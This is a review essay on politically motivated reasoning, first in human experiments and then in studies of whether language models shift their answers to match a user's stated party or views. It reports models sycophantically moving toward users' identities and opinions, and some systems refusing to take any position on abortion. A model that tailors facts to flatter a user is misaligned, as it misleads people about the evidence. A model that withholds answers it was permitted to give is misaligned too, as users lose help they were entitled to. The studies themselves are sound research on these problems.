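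On gun control, the original topic, the results leaned against Kahan's prediction. The less numerate half of participants were 19 points more likely to be correct when the answer suited their politics, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. This contrast could be due to chance, and the results on taxation leaned weakly in the direction Kahan had predicted.

Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent study that reproduced the numeracy effect, in Australia, six that failed to, and three with mixed results, including the one by Persson and colleagues. The count depends partly on how a researcher defines the effect. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) tested 746 western Europeans on immigration policy and wrote that they had reproduced the effect, but also reported that highly numerate people were no more polarised. Stagnaro and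 colleagues listed that study as a failure to reproduce the effect.

The simpler political bias has replicated much better. In the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their political identity. This gap is considerably smaller than those in the original experiment, but the sample was twice as large and the estimate much more precise.

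Some of this bias seems to depend on how hard the calculation is. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a similar table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for extremism. When they showed participants the table again with an explanation of how to calculate the answer, the bias fell only slightly. In a second experiment they put percentages in the table, and the bias fell substantially. People determined to protect their group might be expected to resist the percentages too. But Kunda said that people believe what they want only as far as the evidence lets them, and percentages are hard to dispute.

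### Liberals and conservatives compared

Kahan's account applies to any group, so both political sides should show the bias, though some psychologists had expected more of it among conservatives. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared the two sides by combining 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, people on both sides judged information that was identical except for whether it supported their politics. They might judge, for instance, the quality of a scientific study or the merits of a policy that the experimenters had credited to one party or the other. Most of the experiments did not use tables of numbers.

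The average bias was a correlation of 0.245, where 0 means no bias and 1 means that judgements depended entirely on whether the information suited the person's politics. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that chance could easily explain. These effects are modest, since squaring the average gives 0.06, which means that political fit accounted for about 6% of the variation in judgements.

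Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected in *False Equivalence* (2019) that the experiments could not support a comparison between liberals and conservatives. The researchers had usually picked topics and materials on which both sides would have something to defend, which made a difference between the sides hard to find. Baron and Jost also denied that the experiments had measured bias, because calling a judgement biased requires a standard for an accurate judgement, and most of the studies had none.

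Ditto (2019) replied that the team had deliberately examined one common form of partisan bias and had been unsure what it would find. Its laboratory had earlier published results on both sides of the question. Other evidence also favours rough equality. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston used a numeracy task and found "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis", according to Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined it.

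Baron and Jost's second complaint is harder to answer and matters more here. Averaging 51 experiments makes an effect more certain, but if none of them separates the effects of wishes from those of prior beliefs, the average won't either. *Bias Is Blind*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the meta-analysis, gives both causes. When people learn that an idea comes from the other party, they expect it to be bad, and loyalty to their own party gives them a motive to find flaws in it.

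### The objection from prior beliefs

Two papers turned this worry into a general criticism of the field. James Druckman and Mary McGrath did so for research on climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand did so for experiments on politics more broadly in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). Their combined argument runs roughly as follows:

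1. To show that a directional goal changes people's judgements, an experimenter has to change the goal and keep fixed everything else that could affect the judgement.
2. The usual experiment changes the result of a study, or the party that backs a policy. The participants bring their political identities with them, and nobody assigns those by chance.
3. People with different political identities also have different beliefs about the issue and trust different sources.
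4. A person who wants only the truth should also be more sceptical of a surprising result than of an expected one, and of a source that has seemed unreliable in the past.
5. People with no directional goal could therefore judge the same evidence differently, in just the way that the experiments found.

Psychologists call this an observational equivalence problem, because two different causes would produce the same observations. Few people dispute that partisans differ in their beliefs and in whom they trust. The fourth step is surprising because it seems that a study's methods are either sound or not, and that an honest judge should rate them the same whatever the result.

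A small calculation shows why that is wrong. Suppose that 70% of studies on a policy are sound and report the truth, and that the other 30% are flawed and report either result with equal probability. One person thinks it 80% likely that the policy works, and another thinks it 20% likely. Both read a study that finds that it works. If *p* is the reader's prior, the probability that the study is sound is:

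0.7*p* / (0.7*p* + 0.15)

The probability that the methods are sound is 0.56/0.71, or 79%, for the believer and 0.14/0.29, or 48%, for the doubter. They judge the same study differently, though neither has made a mistake or been swayed by what they want to be true. Lord, Ross and Lepper's students disagreed about the death penalty studies in much the same way.

In this example both people become more confident that the policy works. The finding is 5.7 times more probable if the policy works than if it doesn't (0.85 against 0.15), so the believer moves from 80% to 96% and the doubter from 20% to 59%. They may also respond by different amounts because they trust the source differently. If the doubter thinks that only 20% of the studies from a particular university are sound, this likelihood ratio drops to 1.5 and the doubter moves only from 20% to 27%. A difference between two people's likelihood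 ratios is therefore weak evidence of a motive until we know whom they trust and why. It is much harder to explain by beliefs and trust why two people would move in opposite directions, unless one of them thinks the source is usually wrong.

This objection may also apply to Kahan's table. The correct answer depends only on the numbers, but prior beliefs about gun control could still affect how carefully people check their work. Someone adding up a restaurant bill is more likely to add it again if the total looks too high. Similarly, a conservative who glances at the table and concludes that a gun ban cut crime may look again just because the answer is surprising.

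Yu and Opfer found some evidence for the prior-belief explanation. Before showing participants the table, they asked them whether gun control would increase or decrease crime, or whether the cream would increase or decrease rashes. When they sorted people by these beliefs instead of by party, they found a pattern like motivated numeracy, in which numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with what they already thought. The pattern also appeared for the skin cream, on which no party has a position.

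That would be strong evidence against group identity if the rest of the study's results made sense. But participants did much worse on the skin-cream problem when its numbers supported their prior belief (37% correct) than when they contradicted it (61%). Neither wanting a conclusion to be true nor already believing it should have that effect. Yu and Opfer also planned this analysis only after their original test had failed, so it needs to be replicated.

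### Replies and better experiments

One reply to the objection is that motives may have produced the prior beliefs. If a person spent ten years reading only newspapers that flattered their party, their confident prior results from those choices, and a calculation that starts from it is not neutral. Hutmacher and colleagues similarly argue that relying on earlier beliefs is reasonable only if one acquired them reasonably, and they cite evidence that people actively choose which sources to trust. This may well be true, but it changes the claim, because the motive would have influenced the person's beliefs years earlier, and an experiment in which someone reads a single study would not detect that influence.

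Others reject the standard behind the objection and hold that people should judge a study's methods without regard to whether they like or expect the result. Taber and Lodge thought that experiments might never settle where reasonable scepticism ends and bias begins, which they called "a critical normative question". The example with the 70% of sound studies suggests that ignoring the result altogether would throw away useful information, because a surprising finding is more likely to come from a flawed study. But a surprising finding justifies only a certain amount of extra doubt, and people could easily apply too much.

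The best replies to the prior-belief explanation come from experiments that measure prior beliefs or make them irrelevant. Stagnaro and colleagues asked participants what they already believed about the policy. People were 6 points more likely to read the table correctly when it agreed with those beliefs. Controlling for this reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 points to 8.1, so prior beliefs do not seem to account for most of that effect. But a survey question measures a belief imperfectly, and a person's party may partly reveal what the question misses, so some of the 8.1 points could still come from prior beliefs.

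In Celniker and Ditto's experiment, which measured people's beliefs about a policy separately from their support for it, some participants judged the methods of a study before they knew its result. Their ratings show how good the methods look to each side when there is no result to welcome or resist, a baseline that most earlier experiments lacked. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, had already presented hiding the results as a way to reduce the bias as well as to detect it. But hiding the results can't by itself separate the effect of a wish from that of a belief, because an honest doubter's rating should also drop once they learn that the study found something surprising. Celniker and Ditto used the separate questions about belief and support to distinguish the two.

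The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment in which prior beliefs should make no difference. In *The Fake News Effect*, he asked people factual questions with numerical answers, on politically charged subjects such as crime and immigration. Participants gave their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A computer then randomly chose between a source that always told the truth and one that always said the opposite. Each participant saw a message from the chosen source, such as "The answer is greater than your guess", and estimated how likely it was to have come from the truthful one.

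The message should not change participants' beliefs about whether its source is truthful. They put the probability that the answer is above their guess at one half, so they should expect a truthful source to say "greater" with probability one half. A lying source would say "greater" only if the answer were lower, which also has probability one half. The likelihood ratio is 1, so anyone who began by thinking the two sources equally likely should still think so, whatever their politics and whatever the message.

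People were more inclined to believe that a message came from the truthful source when it pointed toward the answer that suited their party. Someone who thinks crime is rising starts with a higher guess, so their guess already reflects that belief, and the belief can't explain why they trust one message more than the other. This experiment answers the objection more directly than the others do.

Thaler's evidence for a motive depends on people giving their true median. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the answer is above the number they gave, they should think a "greater" message is 60% likely to be from the truthful source, and no motive is needed to explain their trust. If partisans tend to give guesses that are less extreme than what they believe, they would seem to trust welcome messages too much. The result is still good evidence of a motive, but it would be stronger if researchers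 could be sure that participants understood the first question and answered it properly.

### Whether the motive is the group

Recent work generally supports a mixture of causes. Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024), in *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, describe favouritism toward one's own side as a robust finding. Hutmacher and colleagues think that both goals and prior beliefs probably contribute to it. They also point out that even the sharpest critics have not denied that motives matter. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand wrote that their criticism does "not imply that reasoning is unaffected by motivation". The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* reports a newer study by the social psychologist Tyler Hubeny on whether partisans' beliefs differ because of the information they have come across or because of their motivations.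 Hubeny, too, concluded that the facts people encounter are only part of the explanation.

It is well established that people judge political evidence more favourably when it suits their side, and liberals and conservatives both do this to a modest degree. There is also reasonable evidence that prior beliefs can't explain all of this bias. The claim that cleverer people are more biased is poorly supported. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy, Need for Cognition, and the Dark Factor of Personality*, for example, participants showed the usual bias, but the evidence on whether numeracy changed it was inconclusive.

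These experiments have not shown that the motive comes from belonging to a group. Kahan, Stagnaro and Thaler all measured people's politics but could not change it. A Democrat may trust a welcome message about gun laws out of loyalty to other Democrats, or because they care about gun laws and want to be right about them. The best argument that the motive comes from the group is that party loyalty predicts bias on subjects that otherwise have little in common, such as guns, climate policy and the death penalty. Separate personal wishes about each subject would not explain why people's biases on all of them follow party loyalty.

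Hutmacher and colleagues also note that some conservatives strongly favour action on climate change, so party is a poor guide to what these people want to be true. Attitudes to guns follow party lines closely in the United States but much less so in many other countries. Researchers may therefore overlook what people want to be true if they measure only party, or the loyalty behind people's views if they measure only views on a single issue.

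A motive of this kind may not need to involve a person's identity. Some psychologists think that all motivated reasoning protects people's self-image, so that a coffee drinker who doubts a health warning about coffee is defending their self-image as well as their habit. Hutmacher and colleagues find this plausible but cite experiments by Stefano Palminteri and others in which a similar bias appeared when people learned by trial and error in abstract tasks that had nothing to do with them. Nobody yet knows whether the same process causes the bias in those tasks and in political arguments. If it does, a reasoner that belongs to no group, and perhaps has no self to protect, could still show the bias.

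## When a user's identity is a good reason to change an answer

A language model sometimes has good reason to answer a Democrat and a Republican differently. In some American states the two parties hold their presidential primaries on different days, so the right answer to "When is the primary?" depends on the user's party. We therefore need a standard for how much an answer should change with the user's identity before we can call a change an error.

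In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) hold that a model errs when it gives a user's claim more weight than the evidence for it justifies. They judge the model by the evidence it had when it answered, not by whether the new answer is true. A model that gives up a false belief only because the user's party rejects it has still made an error by this standard.

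A model can also change its answers too little. One that never changed them would pass a test for sycophancy but fail this standard. In tests on factual questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%). But it also accepted suggestions from a more credible source far less often (27% against 98%), including when the suggestion was correct.

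### Changes that identity can justify

The user's identity may be evidence about the claim. If someone asks whether most of their friends voted for Donald Trump, learning that they are a Republican should raise the model's estimate of the probability that they did, because people tend to have friends who share their politics. Identity may also settle what an ambiguous question means. A Republican who asks for the date of the primary is probably asking about the Republican primary.

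A user's identity may also affect which answer is useful. A conservative who wants something to read about climate policy may get the most out of a conservative economist's case for a carbon tax. Developers want models to notice such things. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

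Tone and examples can change too. A model might explain inflation to a farmer through the price of animal feed and to a nurse through hospital wages, while giving both the same causes. For this reason, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that tests which describe a user to a model may confuse personalisation with sycophancy.

However, tone also affects what people believe. A reply full of "some experts suggest" leaves a different impression from a flat statement of the same fact. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures that impression by having two AI judges read a reply and estimate what its writer would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. A price of 70 cents means the reply expresses a probability of 70%. If the replies to the farmer and the nurse get the same price, the model has changed how it presents the claim but not how likely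 it judges the claim to be.

### What a party label would have to prove

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.95 to the claim that violent crime fell last year. When the user mentions their party and nothing else, the model gives 0.70. In odds, it has moved from 19 to 1 down to 7 to 3:

likelihood ratio = (7/3) / 19 = 0.123, or about 1/8

By Bayes' rule, the model would have to treat the party label as roughly eight-to-one evidence against the claim, meaning that the user would be about eight times as likely to belong to this party if crime had not fallen as if it had. One year's crime figures do not change party membership nearly that much. If 30% of people would belong to the party if crime had fallen and 31% if it had not, the model's probability should fall from 95% to 94.8%.

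The numbers also fail a test that doesn't depend on what the label is worth. Suppose that 30% of the people who ask this question belong to the party. Before the model knows a user's party, its probability should equal the average of the probabilities it would give once it knew. Even if it were completely certain of the claim when talking to everybody else, that average would be only:

0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.91

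The model said 0.95, so no set of beliefs about the party could make its answers consistent.

A user's party label gives the model almost no new evidence about crime. The label indicates what the user probably thinks, and people's opinions are evidence, but the model has already learned from its training text what members of each party tend to say about crime. Botas and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they restrict their test to questions on which users are very unlikely to have evidence that the model lacks.

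A user's identity is a good reason to change an answer when their job gives them direct knowledge. Suppose old records make a model 95% sure that a town adds fluoride to its water, and the user says, "I manage the treatment plant, and we stopped last month." If a user is 80 times more likely to say this when it is true than when it is false, the odds that the town still adds fluoride fall from 19 to 1 to 19 to 80, a probability of about 19%. A model that only went down to 70% would have changed its estimate too little.

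The job matters because it makes the user's statement reliable. Without the statement, the job would be little evidence of whether the town still adds fluoride. Managing a plant also doesn't give anyone direct knowledge of whether fluoride affects children's intelligence, so the manager's opinion on that should influence the model's answer much less. The figure of 80 also has to allow for users who lie about their jobs. Shapira and colleagues leave open how much weight a model should give to claimed expertise, which they think depends on the model's role and the stakes.

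### BASIL

The examples above use invented likelihoods, but *BASIL* (Bayesian Assessment of Sycophancy in LLMs; Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) gets them from the model itself. In one task, a model reads part of a negotiation and gives its prior probability of a deal. It then states how likely a piece of evidence, such as both speakers being willing to compromise, would be if there were a deal. The researchers also need the probability of that evidence if there were no deal. Finally, they tell the model the evidence, and it gives its posterior probability of a deal.

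If X is the outcome and E the evidence, the model's own numbers imply that the posterior should be:

P(X given E) = P(E if X) × P(X) / [P(E if X) × P(X) + P(E if not X) × (1 − P(X))]

Suppose a model assigns a prior probability of 50% to a negotiation having ended in a deal, and assigns the evidence a probability of 60% if there was a deal and 20% if there wasn't. By Bayes' rule, the posterior should be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If the model's answer is 90%, it is 15 points higher than its own estimates imply. The method doesn't require knowing whether the negotiation ended in a deal, so it also works on questions with no agreed answer.

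Atwell and colleagues had models predict how conversations would end, judge whether actions were moral, and judge whether behaviour was socially acceptable. In the last task, the evidence was the country where the behaviour took place. They reported results for six models: two small versions of Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B, Phi-4, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked for the posterior with no opinion in the prompt, after a named third person had predicted the outcome, and after the user had predicted it. The third person served as a control, because anyone's opinion might be evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses a related control, in which the model gets the same information either as a reference note or as the user's own claim.

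All six models moved toward the user's opinion. On average, that opinion multiplied the odds by about 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 54%, and by about 3.2 for the smallest Llama, enough to raise it to 76%. Most of GPT-4o mini's shift also appeared when the opinion was a third person's. A third person's opinion had almost no effect on the smallest Llama, so its shift depended on the opinion being the user's.

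Atwell and colleagues count the extra effect of the user's opinion as sycophancy. This is reasonable if the user knows no more than the third person, but a user who took part in the negotiation might know much more.

The models were poor at applying Bayes' rule even without an opinion in the prompt. Their posteriors were typically off by 20 to 45 percentage points, and adding the user's opinion changed this error by no more than 6 points in either direction. The opinion usually reduced the error when a model had moved too little on the evidence. It usually increased the error when the model had already moved too far, since raising a number that is already too high makes it less accurate.

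A more serious weakness is that the required posterior does not count the user's opinion as evidence, so even a small, sensible move toward a well-informed user can count as an error. The study also varied users' opinions but not their identities. To extend it to the crime example, an experimenter would ask the model how likely the user would be to belong to the party if crime had fallen and if it had not. If the model gave the same probability in both cases, the required posterior would still be 0.95, and an answer of 0.70 would be inconsistent with the model's own probabilities.

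### Whether the numbers are beliefs

Atwell and colleagues call these probabilities "beliefs", but they mean only what the model states when asked, not its internal states. Stated probabilities would be a poor guide to bias if they had little to do with the model's other behavior. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) argues that a model's probabilities must at least be consistent with one another before anyone can treat them as posteriors. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also tests the model's actions. If a model's decisions track the truth better than its stated probabilities do, those probabilities leave out something the model is using.

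The best evidence that models' stated probabilities reflect their beliefs comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder gave nine models the same cases with 16 different prompts. For a patient who might have kidney disease, for instance, a model would state a probability, decide whether to order a test, and accept or refuse bets. The researchers then tried to predict each response from the others, assuming that a single degree of belief lay behind them all. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive accuracy that the researchers got from using all the other responses. For weak models, it predicted the other responses much less well. BASIL's method is therefore probably sounder for today's leading models than for most of the small ones that Atwell and colleagues tested.

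### Asking the same model twice

Differing prior beliefs complicate studies of partisans because no experimenter can ask the same person a question once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. With a model, the experimenter can ask the same question in two new conversations and add "I am a Republican" to one of them. The model is identical in both and no memory carries over between them, so differing prior beliefs cannot explain a difference in its answers.

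One pair of answers is not enough, because models choose their words partly at random. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write. So an experimenter has to repeat each version many times. It also helps to include a label that should not matter, since any extra sentence might change an answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares prompts that describe the user, describe somebody else, or include no description. If the wrong description has the same effect as the right one, the model is responding to the presence of a description, not its content.

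The same design can show whether a label changes how a model weighs evidence. Suppose a study raises the model's probability for a claim from 50% to 80% when there is no label, a likelihood ratio of 4. With the label, the model starts at 30%. If the study then raises the probability to 63%, the ratio is still 4, and the label has changed only the starting point. If the study raises it to only 46%, the ratio has dropped to 2, and the model gives the same study less weight. Only the second result resembles directional motivated reasoning about the study.

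But the model may also read the label as a request for a particular answer. So although the experiment removes differences in prior beliefs, it may introduce differences in instructions. The prompt used by Fu and colleagues already seemed to invite a tailored answer, and it also told the model not to mention the user's social category. A model could reasonably conclude that it should use the user's background without saying so.

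Experimenters can reduce this problem by saying explicitly what they want. Shapira and colleagues told four recent models that their score depended only on factual correctness. In one version the user would see the answer, and in the other only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief shifted the models toward the wrong answer by about the same amount in both. This is evidence against the idea that the models were tailoring their answers to please a user who would see them. It also suggests that an implied request for agreement was not the only cause, since the models were told that only accuracy counted. However, these were exam questions on which the user had stated an opinion, and the models may have treated that opinion as evidence. A party label alone could affect answers to a political question differently.

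### A policy question

The standard is harder to apply when a question mixes fact and value. In one of the invented news items that Fu and colleagues used, stricter air quality rules increased new investment in renewable energy projects by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs by 12%. Suppose a user says they are a conservative and asks whether their county should adopt such rules.

As with any policy question, the label should not change the model's estimate of what the rules would do. It can justify covering some effects first, because this user may be more worried about local businesses. It is less clear whether the label can justify a different recommendation, because "should the county" can mean what would be best for everyone who lives there, and then the user's values are only some of those that count.

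A person's party is also an uncertain guide to their values, so instead of guessing, the model could tell any user which priorities would favour the rules and which would count against them.

Fu and colleagues' main measure was an overall left-right score for each reply, which cannot separate a justified change of recommendation from a distorted account of the facts. Their AI judges also marked whether a reply left out one side's facts, hedged unevenly, treated one position as the only defensible one, or made moral judgements that went beyond the evidence. Whatever the user's values, leaving out facts or hedging unevenly is an error under this standard if it gives the user a false idea of what the rules would do. A moral judgement may be acceptable if the user asked for one and the model makes clear which values it is based on.

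An experimenter could make the case easier to judge by including the user's values in the prompt. For example, the user could say how large a rise in business costs they would accept for a given improvement in air quality. The party label would then add little information about what the user wants, so the user's values could no longer justify changing the answer much in response to the label. Few real users describe their priorities so exactly, so in ordinary conversation a model has to ask about them, guess, or give an answer that covers more than one set of priorities.

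## How a stated identity moves models' answers to questions of political opinion

Questions of political opinion have no correct answer, so experiments on them mostly measure how far and in which direction an answer moves when the user's stated identity changes. The movement is often large, but it is harder to tell how the model interpreted the identity.

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran one of the first such experiments for *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They had a language model write short biographies of imaginary users, some liberal and some conservative, and placed one before each political question. Models tended to choose the answer the imaginary user would prefer. Larger models did so more often, and training on human ratings did not remove the tendency. Because each biography contained many details, the experiment could not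 show which ones the models were responding to.

*Framing the Narrative* later separated the effects of these details by combining different political ideologies, races, genders, ages and levels of education into 2,700 user profiles. It tested ten models on political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The models' answers moved left when the user was described as liberal and right when the user was described as conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than any of the other four characteristics.

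### "I am" and "You are"

*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model responds differently to a user's identity than to one assigned to it. The study used 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that compares voters' answers with political parties' official answers. Some prompts introduced the user as a leading member of parliament ("I am"), and others told the model that it was that politician ("You are"). Both gave the politician's name, party, gender, year of birth and education.

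Telling a model that its user was a particular politician had a similar effect to telling the model that it was that politician. The researchers had expected a model to adapt only partly to the user but to take on an assigned role completely. With no introduction, GPT-3.5's answers scored 54.7% for agreement with the conservative CDU/CSU. The score rose to 63.4% when the user claimed to be Friedrich Merz, then the party's parliamentary leader, and to 67.8% when the prompt told the model that it was Merz. For the Green leader, the user's identity had the larger effect, raising agreement with the Greens from 63.5% to 73.0%, compared with 70.0% for the assigned role.

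Batzner and colleagues concluded that "personalization" described these changes better than "sycophancy", because the scores could not show whether a model was trying to please anyone. Their caution is reasonable, because someone who writes "I am Friedrich Merz" above a questionnaire may want the model to fill it in as Merz would. Merz is also famous, so the model could have used information about him rather than its associations with conservatives in general.

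Later experiments used newer models and replaced famous politicians with ordinary group labels. They also began to separate a user's identity from the user's opinions, and some counted refusals to answer as a separate result.

### One sentence before a survey question

In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used three sets of questions: the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of the American public. They first asked every question without an introduction. They then repeated the two shorter sets and the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most under several conditions. They collected 30,990 responses in total.

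The main preambles were "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question" and the same sentence with "conservative Republican" in place of "progressive Democrat". Nothing else in the prompt changed.

For the survey questions, Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far each of a model's answers was from the answers Democrats and Republicans gave. Suppose a question has four options, from most liberal to most conservative. Democrats split 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% across them, and Republicans split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A model that picks the most liberal option is on average 0.75 steps away from a Democrat's answer and 2 steps away from a Republican's, so its answer counts as closer to the Democrats' answers.

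The table gives the range across models for the 500 survey questions. Its last column gives averages across models from the earlier test, in which models predicted which answer the asker wanted to hear. That test used the 30 most partisan questions and produced 2,038 usable replies across all the preambles.

| Preamble | Answers closer to Democrats (500 questions) | Model thinks the asker wants the Democratic-leaning answer (30 questions) |
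|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

All six models went from answering mostly like Democrats to mostly like Republicans. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed most, ending at 14 to 15%. The Political Compass Test gave a similar result on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). DeepSeek-R1, for example, moved from −1.26 to +0.73. Only GPT-4o stayed left of center, moving from −1.12 to −0.50.

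When the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI, the share of answers closer to Democrats changed by no more than five points, so the models were not simply reacting to an extra sentence. Random variation in their replies was not responsible either, since repeating the main conditions several times gave almost the same results.

### Why the models moved further to the right

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved eight times as far toward the conservative Republican as toward the progressive Democrat. That ratio depends heavily on their measure, which counts a leftward shift as a reduction in the distance from Democrats' answers. If a model already gives a typical Democrat's answer, the measure doesn't count any further move left.

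The share of answers closer to Democrats has a similar limit. It starts at 70 to 77%, so it can rise by at most 30 points but can fall by 70 or more. The Democratic preamble produced between a third and three-quarters of the largest possible rise, and the Republican preamble produced roughly 40 to 80% of the largest possible fall. Measured this way, the two shifts are much closer in size than the eight-to-one ratio suggests. Törnberg and Schimmel also say that their results are consistent with a ceiling on leftward movement.

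They also claim that when a prompt doesn't say who is asking, models lean left because they assume the asker is an academic or pollster who expects a left-leaning answer, and partly adapt to that person. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

Other results from the same study make this a weak explanation for most of the left lean. The models placed the imagined asker almost exactly in the middle of a political scale, at 3.9 on a range from 1 to 7. When the asker claimed to be an ordinary American answering a survey, or a retiree who had received one in the post, the models' answers moved right less than a tenth as far as they did for a conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly to suit an academic, replacing the academic with a retiree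 should have made more difference. A model may also pick the Democratic-leaning answer as the one the asker wants because it treats that answer as correct and predicts that people want correct answers.

### Were the models following an instruction?

The models may have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction. Their descriptions of what the asker wanted cannot rule this out, because a model that did so would also describe the asker as wanting a Republican answer.

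Törnberg and Schimmel's comparison between models is not strong evidence either. It rests on a correlation of 0.80 between how far left the models leaned at the start and how far right they moved for the conservative asker. With only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.98. And because the shift is the end point minus the starting point, a model that starts further left will tend to show a larger shift even if its starting point doesn't affect where it ends.

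We can estimate the size of this effect from the 30 most partisan questions, for which the paper gives each model's average distance from Democrats' answers. Models that started closer to the Democrats tended to move further away, with a correlation of 0.83. If the starting and end points had been unrelated but just as spread out, this correlation would still have been about 0.57. Models that started closer also tended to end further away, but that correlation is 0.55, which could easily be chance with only six models.

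Two of the less prominent preambles provide better evidence against the explanation that the models are following an implied instruction. In one, the asker was a researcher "studying policy attitudes" at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and in the other, a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress. Neither preamble sounds like a request to answer as a conservative or a progressive. The models still moved more for the conservative institution than for the progressive one, although the shifts were smaller than with explicit party labels. So something other than an implied instruction probably causes some of the movement, but the wording of the main preambles may account for much of the rest.

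### Views revealed in conversation

People seldom state their party before asking a question. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used scripted users who gradually revealed their views and then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?" The users pressed twice for a clear answer without indicating which one they wanted. Two AI judges scored the replies from six newer systems across 7,500 conversations.

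Timoneda counted a reply as a refusal if it set out both sides without taking a position. Earlier studies often scored such replies as moderate, which matters because five of the six systems refused at least three-quarters of the time on abortion. Google's Gemma 4 refused in all 900 of its replies. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users but in only 3% of its replies to everyone else. Its positions did not consistently favour the conservative side, so the user's views affected whether Claude took a position more than which position it took.

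OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly always answered. On a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 6.8 with no information about the user, 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. These shifts of about 1.6 and 2.0 points are nearly symmetric, and GPT-5.5 started fairly near the middle of the scale. This supports the view that starting positions explain much of the asymmetry in Törnberg and Schimmel's results.

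Other systems showed different asymmetries. When xAI's Grok 4.3 took a position on abortion, it agreed with strongly conservative users but gave strongly liberal users an answer slightly more restrictive than the midpoint. Grok 3, an earlier release, had accommodated liberals as well. Whether a model accommodates conservatives more than liberals therefore depends on the system and can change between releases.

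These users had stated opinions about abortion, so the shifts on that question are responses to opinion as well as identity. A later question about gun control is a cleaner test because the users had said nothing about guns. All six systems could place the users correctly on a scale from conservative to liberal, but Timoneda found that only Grok also accommodated them on gun control. A system can evidently infer a user's politics without using them to answer a new question.

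Timoneda also had users say whether they liked pineapple on pizza. All six systems moved toward the user's taste, including Gemma, which had refused every question about abortion. An inability to adapt to users therefore does not explain the systems' restraint on abortion. The result also shows that a model can move toward a user when no political group is involved.

### Identity and opinion tested separately

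Fu and colleagues tested the effect of identity on opinion using 450 policy dilemmas, split equally among the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each dilemma, GPT-4.1 wrote a fictional news item with evidence for both sides. In one item, a higher minimum wage raised low-paid workers' hourly earnings by 20%, while 12% of small businesses moved to areas with lower wage requirements.

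Thirteen models then gave an opinion on each news item in up to 200 words. The prompt contained the news item alone or with the user's identity, an opinion from the user, or both. The identities were nine types of American voter that the Pew Research Center described in 2021, ranging from the "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". Three AI judges scored every reply from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

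A stated identity alone moved all thirteen models toward the position they associated with the user's group, but the size of the effect varied widely. The gap between the shifts for right-leaning and left-leaning identities was 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5, a Chinese model, compared with 4.6 for Llama 3.3 and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2.

Stated opinions produced almost the reverse ranking. Llama's replies to right-leaning and left-leaning opinions differed by 10.3 points and Mistral's by 8.3. Kimi answered further to the left when the user argued for the right. Across all thirteen models, the rank correlation between susceptibility to identity and susceptibility to opinions was −0.76, where −1 would mean that the rankings were exact opposites. Fu and colleagues advise caution about the precise order because there were so few models. But the correlation is strong enough to show that a test using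 only stated opinions can miss models that respond strongly to identity.

Each identity, however, was described in a paragraph summarising Pew's findings about the group, including some of its political views. The description of Faith and Flag Conservatives said that they favoured military strength over diplomacy, and some of the dilemmas were about military spending. For such questions, the prompt nearly stated the group's opinion, so the model did not have to infer it from a stereotype.

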